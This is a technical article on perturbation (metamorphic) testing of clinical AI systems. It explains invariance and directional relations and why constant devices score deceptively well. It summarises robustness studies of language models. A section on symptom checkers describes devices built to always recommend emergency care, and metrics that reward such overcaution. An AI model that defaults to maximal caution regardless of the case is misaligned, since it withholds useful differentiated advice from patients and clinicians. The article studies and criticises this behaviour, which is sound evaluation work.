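# Perturbation tests for clinical AI: which input changes must leave the output unchanged and which must change it

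## What is a perturbation test?

A perturbation test checks a clinical AI system by changing one thing in a patient's description and comparing the system's answers before and after. Clinical AI here means software that takes in information about a patient, as free text or as numbers from the record, and returns something a clinician might act on. Developers usually evaluate such software by counting how often it gives the right answer for past patients. Perturbation tests supplement that count and work even when nobody knows the right answer.

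Take this patient:

> A 67-year-old woman, two days after a hip replacement, reports feeling tired. Her temperature is 37.1 °C, she takes 16 breaths a minute, and her oxygen saturation is 96% on room air.

Suppose a hospital uses software that estimates, from a description like this one, the probability that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. A tester replaces "oxygen saturation" with its usual abbreviation, "SpO2". Nothing about the woman has changed, so the estimate should stay the same. The tester then returns to the original text and lowers her oxygen saturation from 96% to 91%. This is a worse condition, so the estimate should go up. If it goes down instead, the tester can conclude that something is wrong without knowing her true probability of deterioration.

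The *device* is the clinical AI system under test, whether or not a regulator classes it as a medical device. Its *output* is the result it returns, which the test compares. The output is a probability in this example, but it can also be a diagnosis, a triage level (how urgently someone must see the patient) or a recommended action. The *source case* is the original description. An *edit*, which much of the literature calls a perturbation, is one stated change to the source case that produces the *edited case*.

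An *invariance relation*, such as the one for the switch to "SpO2", requires that a given edit leave the output unchanged within a set tolerance, while a *directional relation*, such as the one for the drop to 91%, requires that the edit move the output in a stated direction. Testers list these relations, with their conditions and tolerances, in a written *specification* that they fix before they run the device. The list leaves out *unspecified edits*, for which clinicians have not agreed on an expected result, and a device can neither pass nor fail them. Changing a patient's sex may also change the clinical content of the case, so *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a comparison of language models with clinicians on triage, tested such swaps only where the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same.

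The number of words an edit changes is a poor guide to how much it changes the clinical meaning. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, give "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" as wordings that should produce the same answer. They contrast this pair with "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain", which differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Automatic measures of text similarity may still rate the two chest-pain sentences as similar.

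Both kinds of relation can take the form of an inequality. Wu, E and Chen (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models*, do this for devices in intensive care. Write f(x) for the output on the source case and f(x′) for the output on the edited case, with ε as the tolerance:

- invariance: |f(x′) − f(x)| < ε
- must not fall: f(x′) ≥ f(x) − ε
- must not rise: f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε

They set ε at 0.05 for invariance and at 0.01 for the other two. Their candidate edits for predicting deterioration include a 5% drop in oxygen saturation and a rise in breathing rate to above 25 a minute. The predicted risk must not fall after either edit. If the woman's estimate was 0.12 before the edit, 0.19 afterwards passes and 0.08 fails, but an unchanged 0.12 also passes. This requirement is weaker than the directional relation defined above, and a *constant device*, which returns the same output for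 every patient, always satisfies it. A stricter version requires f(x′) ≥ f(x) + δ, where δ is a minimum movement greater than zero.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

In software testing, an *oracle* is a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct for any input. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009) describes the *oracle problem* as occurring when no oracle exists, or when working out the correct output is possible in theory but too difficult in practice.

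A clinical device's output can be hard to check for several reasons. A risk estimate of 0.12 for one woman is nearly impossible to refute, because she will either deteriorate or not, and both outcomes are compatible with 0.12. Van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, hold that there is "no real ground truth in clinical data", because a record shows only one of the many pathways a patient might have taken. Yang, Troup and Ho (2017), in *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software*, add that if people could easily check a classifier's answers, they would not have needed to build it. Checking is even harder when the device runs on a large language model. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the expected output may be ambiguous or too expensive to obtain.

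Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two outputs, so the tester doesn't need to know whether either is correct. The standard example is a program that computes the sine of a number to 100 digits. Nobody can say offhand what the hundredth digit should be for x = 1.234, but sin(π − x) = sin x for every x. So the tester runs the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. If they agree, that doesn't prove the program is correct, because a program that returned twice the sine of every number would also pass.

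*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. A large network has too many routes for anyone to compare them all. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a. A program that updates its distances wrongly will probably return two different numbers.

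Another of their examples is a program for solving simultaneous equations, where the order of the equations should make no difference. With a fault they had planted in it, the program solved a set of three equations correctly but reported "no solution" when two of the equations were swapped. Checking only the first answer, by substituting it back into the equations, would have missed the fault.

The method has also caught a mistake that nobody had planted. Chen, Ho and colleagues applied it to GNLab, a program that simulates how genes switch one another on and off. One of their relations was that adding a zero-strength link between two genes must leave every output unchanged. GNLab failed this test because the formula its developer had chosen to convert link strengths still gave a zero-strength link a weak effect.

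As the 1998 report pointed out, all of this takes knowledge of the subject, which for a clinical device is medicine. Unlike the sine identity, which is a theorem and has no exceptions, "lower oxygen saturation means higher risk" is a clinical expectation that may have some. Yang and colleagues distinguish relations that follow from an algorithm's specification, which serve to verify the software, from those that come mainly from users' expectations, which serve to validate it. Most clinical relations are of the second kind. When a device violates one, either the device or the expectation is wrong, and someone with clinical knowledge has to decide which.

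### From software testing to clinical text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method that extended perturbation testing from programs with exact answers to programs that process language. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues divided tests into three types and tried them on, among other things, commercial services that classify a text's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral.

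A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers, each aimed at one ability. For example, a sentiment model should classify "The food is not poor" as positive or neutral. An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output, such as replacing one place name with another in a tweet about an airline. A *directional expectation test* makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its sentiment more positive. In late 2019, Google's sentiment service changed its prediction in 20.8% of the place-name tests, and its score became clearly more positive in 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase.

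Only the minimum functionality test needs a known correct answer. Its clinical counterpart would be a textbook case with an agreed diagnosis. Invariance and directional tests can run on unlabelled text because they compare the program's outputs before and after an edit. Perturbation testing of clinical devices uses these two types. Van Aken and colleagues adapted them for hospital notes, changing one patient characteristic at a time and leaving the rest of each note alone.

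Researchers have since applied the method to large language models on a much larger scale. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, implemented 36 relations for general language tasks and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) reports an average failure rate of 18%, with up to 80% for individual relations. Given the models tested, these rates are weak evidence about current systems. A more lasting finding is that only about 62% of the 937 failures the team checked by hand were real. In the other cases, a paraphrase may have changed the meaning, for instance, or the two outputs may have differed but both been acceptable. Automatic tests are easy to run in large numbers, but many of the failures they report will be false.

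*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used both kinds of comparison. It gave three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) short clinical cases that forced a choice between two options. The researchers reworded the phrases that carried the ethical weight of each case, replacing between a fifth and all of the words, and ran each version ten times. The amount of rewording was almost uncorrelated with how often a model departed from its usual decision (rank correlation 0.046). Reversing the ethical content of the phrase made such departures far more frequent. The reversal was needed to interpret the rewording result, because a model that ignored the phrase altogether would also have kept its usual decision when the phrase was reworded.

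### How this differs from accuracy on a test set

A test set is a collection of past cases that the developers kept out of training and whose answers are known. Accuracy is the share of those cases that the device gets right. For devices that return a probability, developers often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

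Both measures are calculated across different patients, who differ in many ways at once. A device may correctly rank a sick man above a healthy woman because he is older and has low blood pressure, while wrongly treating his low oxygen saturation as a good sign. Wu and colleagues describe a hypothetical device with an AUROC of 0.87 that predicts a lower risk of death as lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in shock, rises into the range of septic shock. Such an error usually lowers the AUROC, so their statement that it leaves the AUROC unchanged is too strong as a general claim. The drop can still be too small to notice when other measurements carry much the same information. A perturbation test keeps those other measurements fixed, so it reveals the error directly.

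CheckList reports an example of this with real models. Two research models for classifying sentiment, BERT and RoBERTa, correctly classified 91.5% and 93.9% of the sentences containing a negation in a standard validation set. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote new sentences with simple negations, such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." BERT misclassified 74.0% of these and RoBERTa 30.2%.

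A tester can also run a perturbation test on a patient who arrived this morning, by editing her case and comparing the two outputs. A test set cannot include her yet because it needs the correct answer for each case. However, the comparison cannot show whether the outputs are too high or too low overall. For example, a device that overstates every patient's risk by the same amount can satisfy every relation in the specification.

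### Why the relation depends on the device's use and on its output

Whether an edit should change the output depends on the task. In CheckList's sentiment tests, changing a place name had to leave the output unchanged. In its tests of software that detects duplicate questions, replacing "England" with "Turkey" in one of two questions about population had to change the answer from "duplicate" to "not duplicate". Likewise, a device that suggests diagnoses should return the same list for "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", but a device that rewrites discharge letters in plain language should handle the two terms differently.

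A single edit can also have different relations for different outputs of the same device. In the GNLab tests, for example, adding an activating link to a gene had to raise the output for that gene and leave the outputs for all other genes unchanged. Van Aken and colleagues found that a higher age in clinical notes raised the predicted probability of acute kidney failure and lowered that of drug abuse, so the relation "older means higher" is usable only for a specified diagnosis.

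The result of a test also depends on whether it compares probabilities or recommended actions. Suppose the hospital's device recommends calling the emergency team whenever the estimate reaches 0.30. Lowering the woman's oxygen saturation to 91% raises her estimate from 0.12 to 0.19, which is the right direction but not enough to change the recommendation. The device passes if the relation requires a higher probability and fails if it requires a different recommendation. A change in probability large enough to change the recommended action is a *threshold crossing*, and clinicians have to say in advance which edits should cause one.

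Now suppose a different patient's estimate is 0.29, and an edit that only abbreviates "oxygen saturation" raises it to 0.31. This change is well within the tolerance of 0.05 that Wu and colleagues use for invariance. It would also pass under CheckList's rule, which counted a failure only if the prediction changed and the probability moved by more than 0.1. But the new estimate crosses the threshold for calling the emergency team. A test that compares actions would record this pair in the *flip rate*, the share of source and edited pairs whose outputs fall in different categories. If the nurses on the ward see only the alarm and never the estimate, the invariance relation has to be about the alarm.

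## Why is a device that never changes its answer useless?

A device that never raises the alarm passes every invariance relation that clinicians could write, including the one for the alarm. Its output is the same before and after any edit, so |f(x′) − f(x)| is 0, which is below any tolerance, and the flip rate is 0%. The same is true of a device that always raises the alarm, or one that puts every patient's risk at 0.12. If the specification contains only invariance relations, a constant device gets a perfect score, and no working device can score higher.

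A device that never changes its answer fails any specification that includes a directional relation with a minimum movement, because that relation requires the output to change by at least a set amount. If the specification has no such relation, a tester can use the usual measures of a diagnostic test to show that the device is worthless.

### What the standard measures give

For a device that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, *sensitivity* is the share of the patients who die for whom it predicted death, and *specificity* is the share of the survivors for whom it predicted survival. A device that predicts death for everybody has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. One that predicts survival for everybody has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so the two figures add up to 1 in both cases.

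A device that guesses at random also has a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. If it predicts death for a share p of patients regardless of their condition, it does so for the same share of those who die and those who survive. Its sensitivity is then p and its specificity is 1 − p. The sum is 1 for any device whose output is unrelated to what happens to the patient, including the constant device, where p is 0 or 1.

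In the AUROC, a tie between two patients counts as half a success. A constant device gives every patient the same output, so every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

The *likelihood ratio* of a result is the factor by which it multiplies the odds that the patient will die:

- for the result "dies": sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- for the result "survives": (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

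The first ratio is 1/1 for a device that always predicts death, and the second is 1/1 for one that always predicts survival. (The other ratio is 0/0 in each case, since the device never returns that result.) Multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change them, so the probability of death is the same after the test as before it, and a doctor learns nothing about the patient from the output.

### A thousand patients and 70 deaths

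When one outcome is rare, a device that never changes its answer can still have high accuracy. Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients die. A device that always returns "survives" is right about the other 930, so its accuracy is 93%. The table compares it with a made-up device that has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80%.

| Measure | Always "survives" | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 80% |
|---|---|---|
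| Deaths it predicts, out of 70 | 0 | 42 |
| False alarms, out of 930 survivors | 0 | 186 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 78.6% |
| Sensitivity + specificity | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| F1, averaged over both classes | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Probability of death after "dies" | never returned | 18.4% |
| Probability of death after "survives" | 7.0% | 3.6% |

The second device is mediocre, but it sorts the patients into a group with an 18.4% risk and a group with a 3.6% risk, while the constant device leaves them all in one group with a 7% risk. The constant device still has the higher accuracy, so anyone who chose between them on that measure would buy it.

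F1 is a common alternative to accuracy. It combines *precision*, the share of a device's predictions of a class that are correct, with *recall*, the share of cases in that class that the device finds. The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For the class "survives", the constant device has a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.96. For "dies", its recall is 0 and its F1 is 0 by convention. The average of the two F1 scores is 0.48, which a reader who didn't know how rare deaths were could easily take for a middling result.

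A device that gives every patient the same probability of death can even be *calibrated*, which means that among the patients given a risk of 7%, about 7% die. If 7% of a unit's patients die, the device only has to return 0.07 every time. A doctor who didn't know the unit's death rate might learn it from the device on the first day, but would learn nothing more after that.

### A language model that nearly always predicted survival

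Published results include a case very close to the left-hand column. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Boll and colleagues (2025) had eight language models predict death in hospital for intensive care patients, 7% of whom died, and edited one vital sign or demographic detail at a time. In one version of the test, where the notes were templates listing only age, gender, ethnicity and vital signs, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had an accuracy of 0.93, an F1 of 0.48 and a flip rate of 1.6%. It had the highest accuracy and the lowest flip rate of the eight models.

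Whether 0.48 points to a constant output depends on how the researchers averaged F1, which the paper does not state. For a device that always predicts survival, F1 would be 0 for deaths alone, 0.90 as an average weighted by class size, and 0.48 as a plain average over the two classes. The appendix gives fairly strong evidence for the plain average. It reports the model's precision as 0.47 and its recall as 0.50. Predicting survival for everybody gives precisions of 0.93 for survival and 0 for death, which average 0.465, and recalls of 1 and 0, which average 0.50.

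The same appendix reports an accuracy of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.00 for a random forest, a conventional machine-learning model. That F1 is consistent with a score calculated for deaths alone. Readers who compare the two F1 figures would think the language model is much better, although always predicting survival would produce either figure, depending on how F1 is calculated.

GPT-OSS-120B changed its predicted category in only 1.6% of the edits, so a clinician who saw only the category would have had very nearly a constant device. But in 82.4% of the edits, its estimated probability of death moved in the direction that Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues expected from the severity of the new value. A device with a constant probability would have failed every edit that made the patient's condition better or worse. The category may have changed so rarely partly because the model predicted whichever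 category had the higher probability, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5 in a group where 7% die. A lower cut-off might turn more of these movements into changes of category, though the 82.4% counts only direction, and a movement in the right direction can be too small to matter.

A flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the edits were. Here 1.6% is a poor result, because most of the edits changed vital signs, many from normal to dangerous values. It would be a good result if all the edits had been paraphrases.

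### Devices that are constant by design

Some symptom checkers, the websites and apps that advise people whether to seek care, are designed to give nearly the same answer every time. *Benchmarking Triage Capability of Symptom Checkers Against That of Medical Laypersons* tested 15 of them. For one comparison, the researchers excluded four that, by design, never recommended self-care or always recommended emergency care. Without these four, average accuracy rose from 30.6% to 41.8% on self-care cases and fell from 80.6% to 79.8% on emergencies. Overcautious checkers do well on emergencies because they also treat many other cases as urgent.

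Caution is reasonable, since sending a healthy person to hospital does less harm than keeping a dying one at home. But a measure that rewards only caution will favour a device that always gives the most urgent advice. *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation* counts advice as safe if it is at least as urgent as the case requires. The checkers gave safe advice in 82.6% of 449 tests and exactly appropriate advice in 57.7%. A device that answered "emergency" every time would have given safe advice in 100% of the tests and exactly appropriate advice in 33%, because 149 of the 449 tests involved emergencies.

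### Four behaviours

A device can be stable or unstable under edits that should not change its answer, and responsive or unresponsive to edits that should. The table shows the four combinations for the woman with the hip replacement, whose estimated risk was 0.12 before any edit. The figures are invented.

| Behaviour | After "oxygen saturation" becomes "SpO2" | After her saturation falls to 91% | What such a device might be |
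|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and responsive | 0.12 | 0.19 | One that meets the specification |
| Stable and unresponsive | 0.12 | 0.12 | A constant device |
| Unstable and responsive | 0.24 | 0.19 | One that changes at everything |
| Unstable and unresponsive | 0.24 | 0.12 | One that has learned which abbreviations go with sicker patients, but not what the number means |

An invariance test alone cannot separate the first two rows, and a directional test alone cannot separate the first and third. Testers therefore need both, preferably on the same source cases, and a joint score should give credit only where a device passes both.

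In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call a model *fickle* if it changes its output when it should not, and *obstinate* if it keeps its output when it should change it. In one example of obstinacy, a model that detects duplicate questions classed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" as a duplicate of a similar question. When they replaced "difference" with "sameness", the model still returned "duplicate", and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

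A device that returns a fresh random number between 0 and 1 for every input is as useless as one that never changes its answer, and both have an AUROC of 0.5. The random device fails nearly every invariance relation, but it would pass every relation that required only some change in the output and about half of those that required a rise. This is a good reason for a directional relation to name the direction, and for testers not to treat a pass as evidence of understanding until they have checked how the device responds to a paraphrase.

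### Excessive invariance

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into this problem before clinical evaluators did. They had concentrated on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Usually, a change too small for a person to notice alters the model's output. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) drew attention to the reverse, in which the content of the image changes but the output does not.

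Their demonstration used a network that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. Only some of the values at its last layer determine the classification. The researchers combined those values from one image with the remaining values from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities, over 1,000 categories, as the first image. An attack on a standard network produced the same kind of failure. The researchers attributed this to the usual training objective, which rewards predicting the label but doesn't encourage a network to use every relevant feature once a few suffice. A clinical device could fail in the same way. If age and diagnosis predicted most deaths in its training data, it might score well on past patients while barely responding to oxygen saturation.

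Training a model to be stable can make it more likely to keep its answer when the answer should change. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more prone to this failure than classifiers without that training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, then measured the effect on images of handwritten digits. They altered each image within a fixed limit, trying to turn it into a different digit, and asked 40 people what they saw.

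One of the models came with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of the test images, it would return the correct original digit however anyone altered the pixels within the limit. The guarantee was sound, but it led to errors when the alterations changed which digit people saw. On 100 images altered by a program, the model returned the original digit 96% of the time but agreed with the human readers on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. A model that never changed its answer would have scored much the same, because people saw a new digit in 37% of the first set and 88% of the second.

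Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to using the size of a change as a stand-in for its effect on meaning. A large change to an image can leave the digit the same, while a small one can turn a 3 into a 5. A model required to ignore all changes below a size limit can still respond to larger, harmless ones if the limit is tight, and will miss small, important ones if it is loose. They also prove that building a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. For clinical text, where one word separates "has chest pain" from "denies chest pain", this rules out an invariance relation such as "changing fewer than five words must not alter the output".

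Chen, Ji and Evans found the same conflict in language models. They trained BERT, a small model by today's standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Training on random synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of antonym attacks, which succeed when the model wrongly keeps its answer, rose from 56% to 63%. Training on both kinds of edit brought the rates to about 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms, both lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy on the original sentences stayed between 83.8% and 84.7% throughout, so measuring accuracy on a test set would not have detected these differences.

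These experiments used digits and small language models, and an antonym does not always change the correct answer, so they don't show that a current clinical device would become obstinate if its developer trained it on paraphrases. Evaluators still have a reason to repeat the directional tests after a developer announces that a new version is more consistent.

### Must-hold and must-change edits on mathematical problems

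Jung and Chang (2026), in *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, used both kinds of edit while a model was running to estimate whether each answer was correct. They used math word problems, whose answers anyone can check exactly. Their *must-hold* edit adds the sentence "All quantities are exactly as stated." Their *must-change* edit alters a condition. In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, and three cities have 260 sheep in total. Changing "twice" to "half" reduces the total to 140.

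They argue that the second edit is needed because a model may have memorised a problem from its training data. Such a model ignores the changed condition and returns 260 again. It also returns 260 after the must-hold edit, where 260 is still correct, so it would pass as reliable if it were tested only for invariance.

The argument is sound, but in their data the must-change edit contributed little. They combined the results of both edits with other features, such as the model's confidence in its own words, into a score that ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.863. Removing the must-change features lowered the AUROC only to 0.854. Those features alone reached 0.516, barely better than chance, while the must-hold features alone reached 0.759. A must-hold edit changed 71.8% of the wrong answers but only 8.9% of the correct ones. A must-change edit failed to change similar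 shares of both, 11.4% of the wrong answers and 10.3% of the correct ones.

There are several possible reasons. Jung and Chang conclude that memorised answers were too rare in these benchmarks to matter. The edits were also imperfect. Only 20% to 27% of the problems in each benchmark allowed a clean reversal such as "twice" to "half". For most of the others, the program doubled a number without checking that the answer depended on it, and nobody audited the edited problems one by one. Some models may therefore have been right to keep their answer. Unstable answers probably played a part too. If an empty sentence changes most wrong answers, a change after a real edit is poor evidence that the model took the edit into account.

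A clinical specification still needs directional relations. The score had to pick out individual wrong answers from models that changed their answer after roughly nine in ten must-change edits, whereas a perturbation test checks whether a device responds at all. A device that never changes its answer would have failed every valid must-change edit. The study does suggest that a directional test is limited by the quality of its edits.

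### When one answer is right for everybody

A device that always gives the same answer can be right for every patient. For example, if a hospital wants every newly admitted adult to have their blood pressure measured, a device that always recommends measuring it is never wrong.

A hospital doesn't need a device that gives the same recommendation for every patient. A line in the admission protocol does the same job, costs less and cannot break down. The recommendation may be excellent, but its value comes from the people who worked out that it suits everybody.

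By the same reasoning, a device whose output varies is unnecessary if all its possible outputs would lead to the same action. The device in the earlier example sorted 1,000 patients into groups with risks of 18.4% and 3.6%. If extra monitoring is so cheap and harmless that it is worth giving to anyone with a risk above 2%, both groups get it and the output changes nobody's care. If monitoring is scarce and worth giving only above 10%, the device determines who gets it, while a constant device would leave all 1,000 patients at 7% and unmonitored.

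If a test set consists of 50 descriptions of a heart attack, a working triage device and a device that always returns "emergency" will give the same correct answers. The tester cannot tell them apart or calculate a specificity, because no patient in the set should receive a different answer. The set also needs patients who can safely stay at home, and edits that remove the alarming findings, after which the triage level must come down.

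## Which changes of wording, order and tone must leave the answer unchanged?

An edit belongs in an invariance relation if a clinician would learn the same things about the patient from both versions. Most kinds of edit meet this requirement only under certain conditions, and a program that makes thousands of edits will eventually make one that fails it.

### Spelling and layout

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, gives "The patient has diabetees" as a harmless misspelling of "The patient has diabetes". The answer must stay the same if a reader can tell with certainty which word the writer meant. Formatting changes, such as doubled spaces or all capitals, usually meet this condition too.

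A typing error in a number often changes the meaning. Dropping one character from "morphine 15 mg" gives "morphine 5 mg", which is also an ordinary dose, so the reader has no sign of the error. Some drug names can also be changed into others by a few wrong letters, as when hydralazine, for high blood pressure, becomes hydroxyzine, for itching. Capitals can matter too, because "Mg 0.5", a low magnesium level, looks like a dose in milligrams when written in lower case. A program that inserts typing errors should therefore leave numbers, units and drug names unchanged.

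Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, edited patient messages and gave the original and edited versions to GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med, a model adapted to medicine. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 questions posted to a Reddit health forum. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to label whether each reply advised the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test, referral or other resource. Language models can reply differently to the same message, so the researchers took the rate at which the advice changed after an edit and subtracted the rate at which it changed between repeated runs on the unedited messages. The table shows the difference in percentage points, averaged over the four models and both sets of messages.

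| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra white space | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |

Every figure except the 0.3 for white space was statistically significant. (Two further edits changed or removed the patient's gender.)

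In the white-space row, blank spaces raised the rate of changed advice on seeing a clinician by only 0.9 percentage points over a repeat run, but they raised the rate of changes from "see a clinician" to "no need" by 4.0 points. If both rates are shares of all cases, changes in the other direction must have become less common. So a meaningless edit made the advice less cautious, and the overall flip rate alone would not have shown most of this effect.

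The same team tested spelling and layout on 1,333 diagnostic cases, most of them exam questions. When the models read each case as a single text, accuracy fell by between 5.2 points (exclamation marks) and 8.7 points (white space). Such similar drops from such different edits are odd, and some other difference between the edited and unedited runs may have contributed. By contrast, Alkaeed cites an earlier result from Bolton and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 kept its F1 score of 0.84 on biomedical questions after three character-level errors. All of these models date from 2024 or before, so the results are weak evidence of how a current device handles a typing error.

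### Synonyms and drug names

Replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnoea", or "Lasix 40 mg" with "furosemide 40 mg", should not change the answer, provided that the terms in each pair refer to exactly the same thing in the country where the hospital uses the device.

Brand names often fail this condition because they can contain more information than the generic name. Percocet contains oxycodone and paracetamol. If a tester replaces "Percocet" with "oxycodone" in the record of a patient with liver failure, the record no longer includes the paracetamol, and a good device should detect that. Some brand names also indicate a slow-release form, which patients take on a different schedule.

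Software that picks synonyms automatically makes cruder mistakes. Alkaeed describes a procedure that replaces each medical term with its closest match in a biomedical vocabulary. In one of his examples, it replaces "auscultation" (listening to the body's sounds) with "stethoscope".

Swapping in synonyms can also damage a question by breaking up a fixed expression. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model replace words with synonyms in three benchmarks and tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. In one question, the edit changed Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities", which might make even a student who knew the theory hesitate. Part of the drop therefore probably reflects damage to the questions.

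The loss was smaller on the clinical benchmark, AMEGA, which has 135 open questions about 20 cases written by physicians. Synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points out of 50. GPT-5-mini lost 2.1 points from a score of 39.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.1 from 38.1. However, many answers can change while the average score drops only slightly, if some improve and others get worse.

### Sentence structure

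A tester can reword "The nurse gave the drug" as "It was the nurse who gave the drug" without changing the facts. The answer must stay the same as long as every word still applies to the same part of the sentence.

"No" is the word most likely to break this condition. In "no chest pain or shortness of breath", it applies to both symptoms. If a program moves the second symptom to the front, the text becomes "shortness of breath, no chest pain", which means the patient is short of breath. Reordering can also change what "left", "only" and "since Tuesday" apply to.

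Published studies disagree about whether sentence structure matters more than vocabulary. Kostić and colleagues found that it matters less. When they rearranged sentences but kept the words, for instance by changing active to passive, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.6 points, compared with 7.7 points when they replaced words with synonyms. On the clinical benchmark, the loss was 0.54 points out of 50.

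Alkaeed found the opposite in tests of GPT-3.5, Llama 3, BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT on 100 multiple-choice medical questions. Depending on the model, the share of valid responses was 98% to 99% for the original questions, about 96% after synonym swaps, and 93% to 95% after changes of structure. He writes in the abstract that models "often break down" when sentences are rearranged, which is strong wording for a drop of about five points. His procedure for changing structure also replaces terms with related ones, and rearrangement is an optional last step, so the test cannot separate the effect of rearrangement from the effect of changing terms. The design of Kostić and colleagues is therefore the better guide.

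For *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (May 2026), Alkaeed and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets in ten ways each, such as expanding abbreviations, switching between active and passive, or replacing clinical terms with lay ones. Language models and a clinician judged that 1,761 of the 2,000 rewordings kept the original meaning. The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, about half of them adapted to medicine. They read each answer directly from the model's probabilities for the options, so chance variation between runs could not affect the results.

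On average, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the dataset. Abbreviations and switches between active and passive voice had the least effect. Reframing the question and replacing clinical language with lay language were among the most disruptive edits. Medical training made no consistent difference.

Averages of this kind understate how many questions are affected by rewording. The researchers also checked whether any rewording of a question turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, and found that this happened for 15% to 37% of questions. The highest rate was for Qwen3-8B-Biomedical on the MedQA dataset, where it was also the most accurate model, with 72% of the original questions right. The lowest was for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which answered only 29% of them correctly, when guessing among the five options would have given 20%. A model that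 is usually wrong can look stable on this measure because rewording rarely makes it right.

Reframing a question should leave the answer unchanged unless the new version asks something different. For a young man with chest pain, the answer to "What is the most likely diagnosis?" may be a strained muscle, while the answer to the similar-sounding "Which diagnosis should we rule out first?" may be a heart attack.

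### Exact unit conversion

A temperature of 38.0 °C is exactly 100.4 °F, so converting one to the other must not change a device's answer, provided the conversion keeps enough digits. Rounding 100.4 °F to 100 °F gives 37.8 °C, and a device that defines fever as 38.0 °C or above should then change its answer.

Unit converters also make mistakes that a clinician would spot at once. A *rise* of 1 °C is a rise of 1.8 °F, but a program that applies the formula for temperature readings will write 33.8 °F. For blood tests, the factor for converting mmol/L to mg/dL depends on the substance, and is about 18 for glucose and about 39 for cholesterol.

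Converting units is an especially useful test for a device that takes numbers from the record, because it shows whether the software reads the unit. A glucose of 126 mg/dL is 7.0 mmol/L, while 126 mmol/L would be an extreme emergency. The large studies of rewording did not test unit conversion. Alkaeed and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to leave numbers and units alone, and none of the nine edits in *The Medium is the Message* converts a unit. A hospital whose laboratory and software use different units therefore has to run this test itself.

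### Order of independent findings

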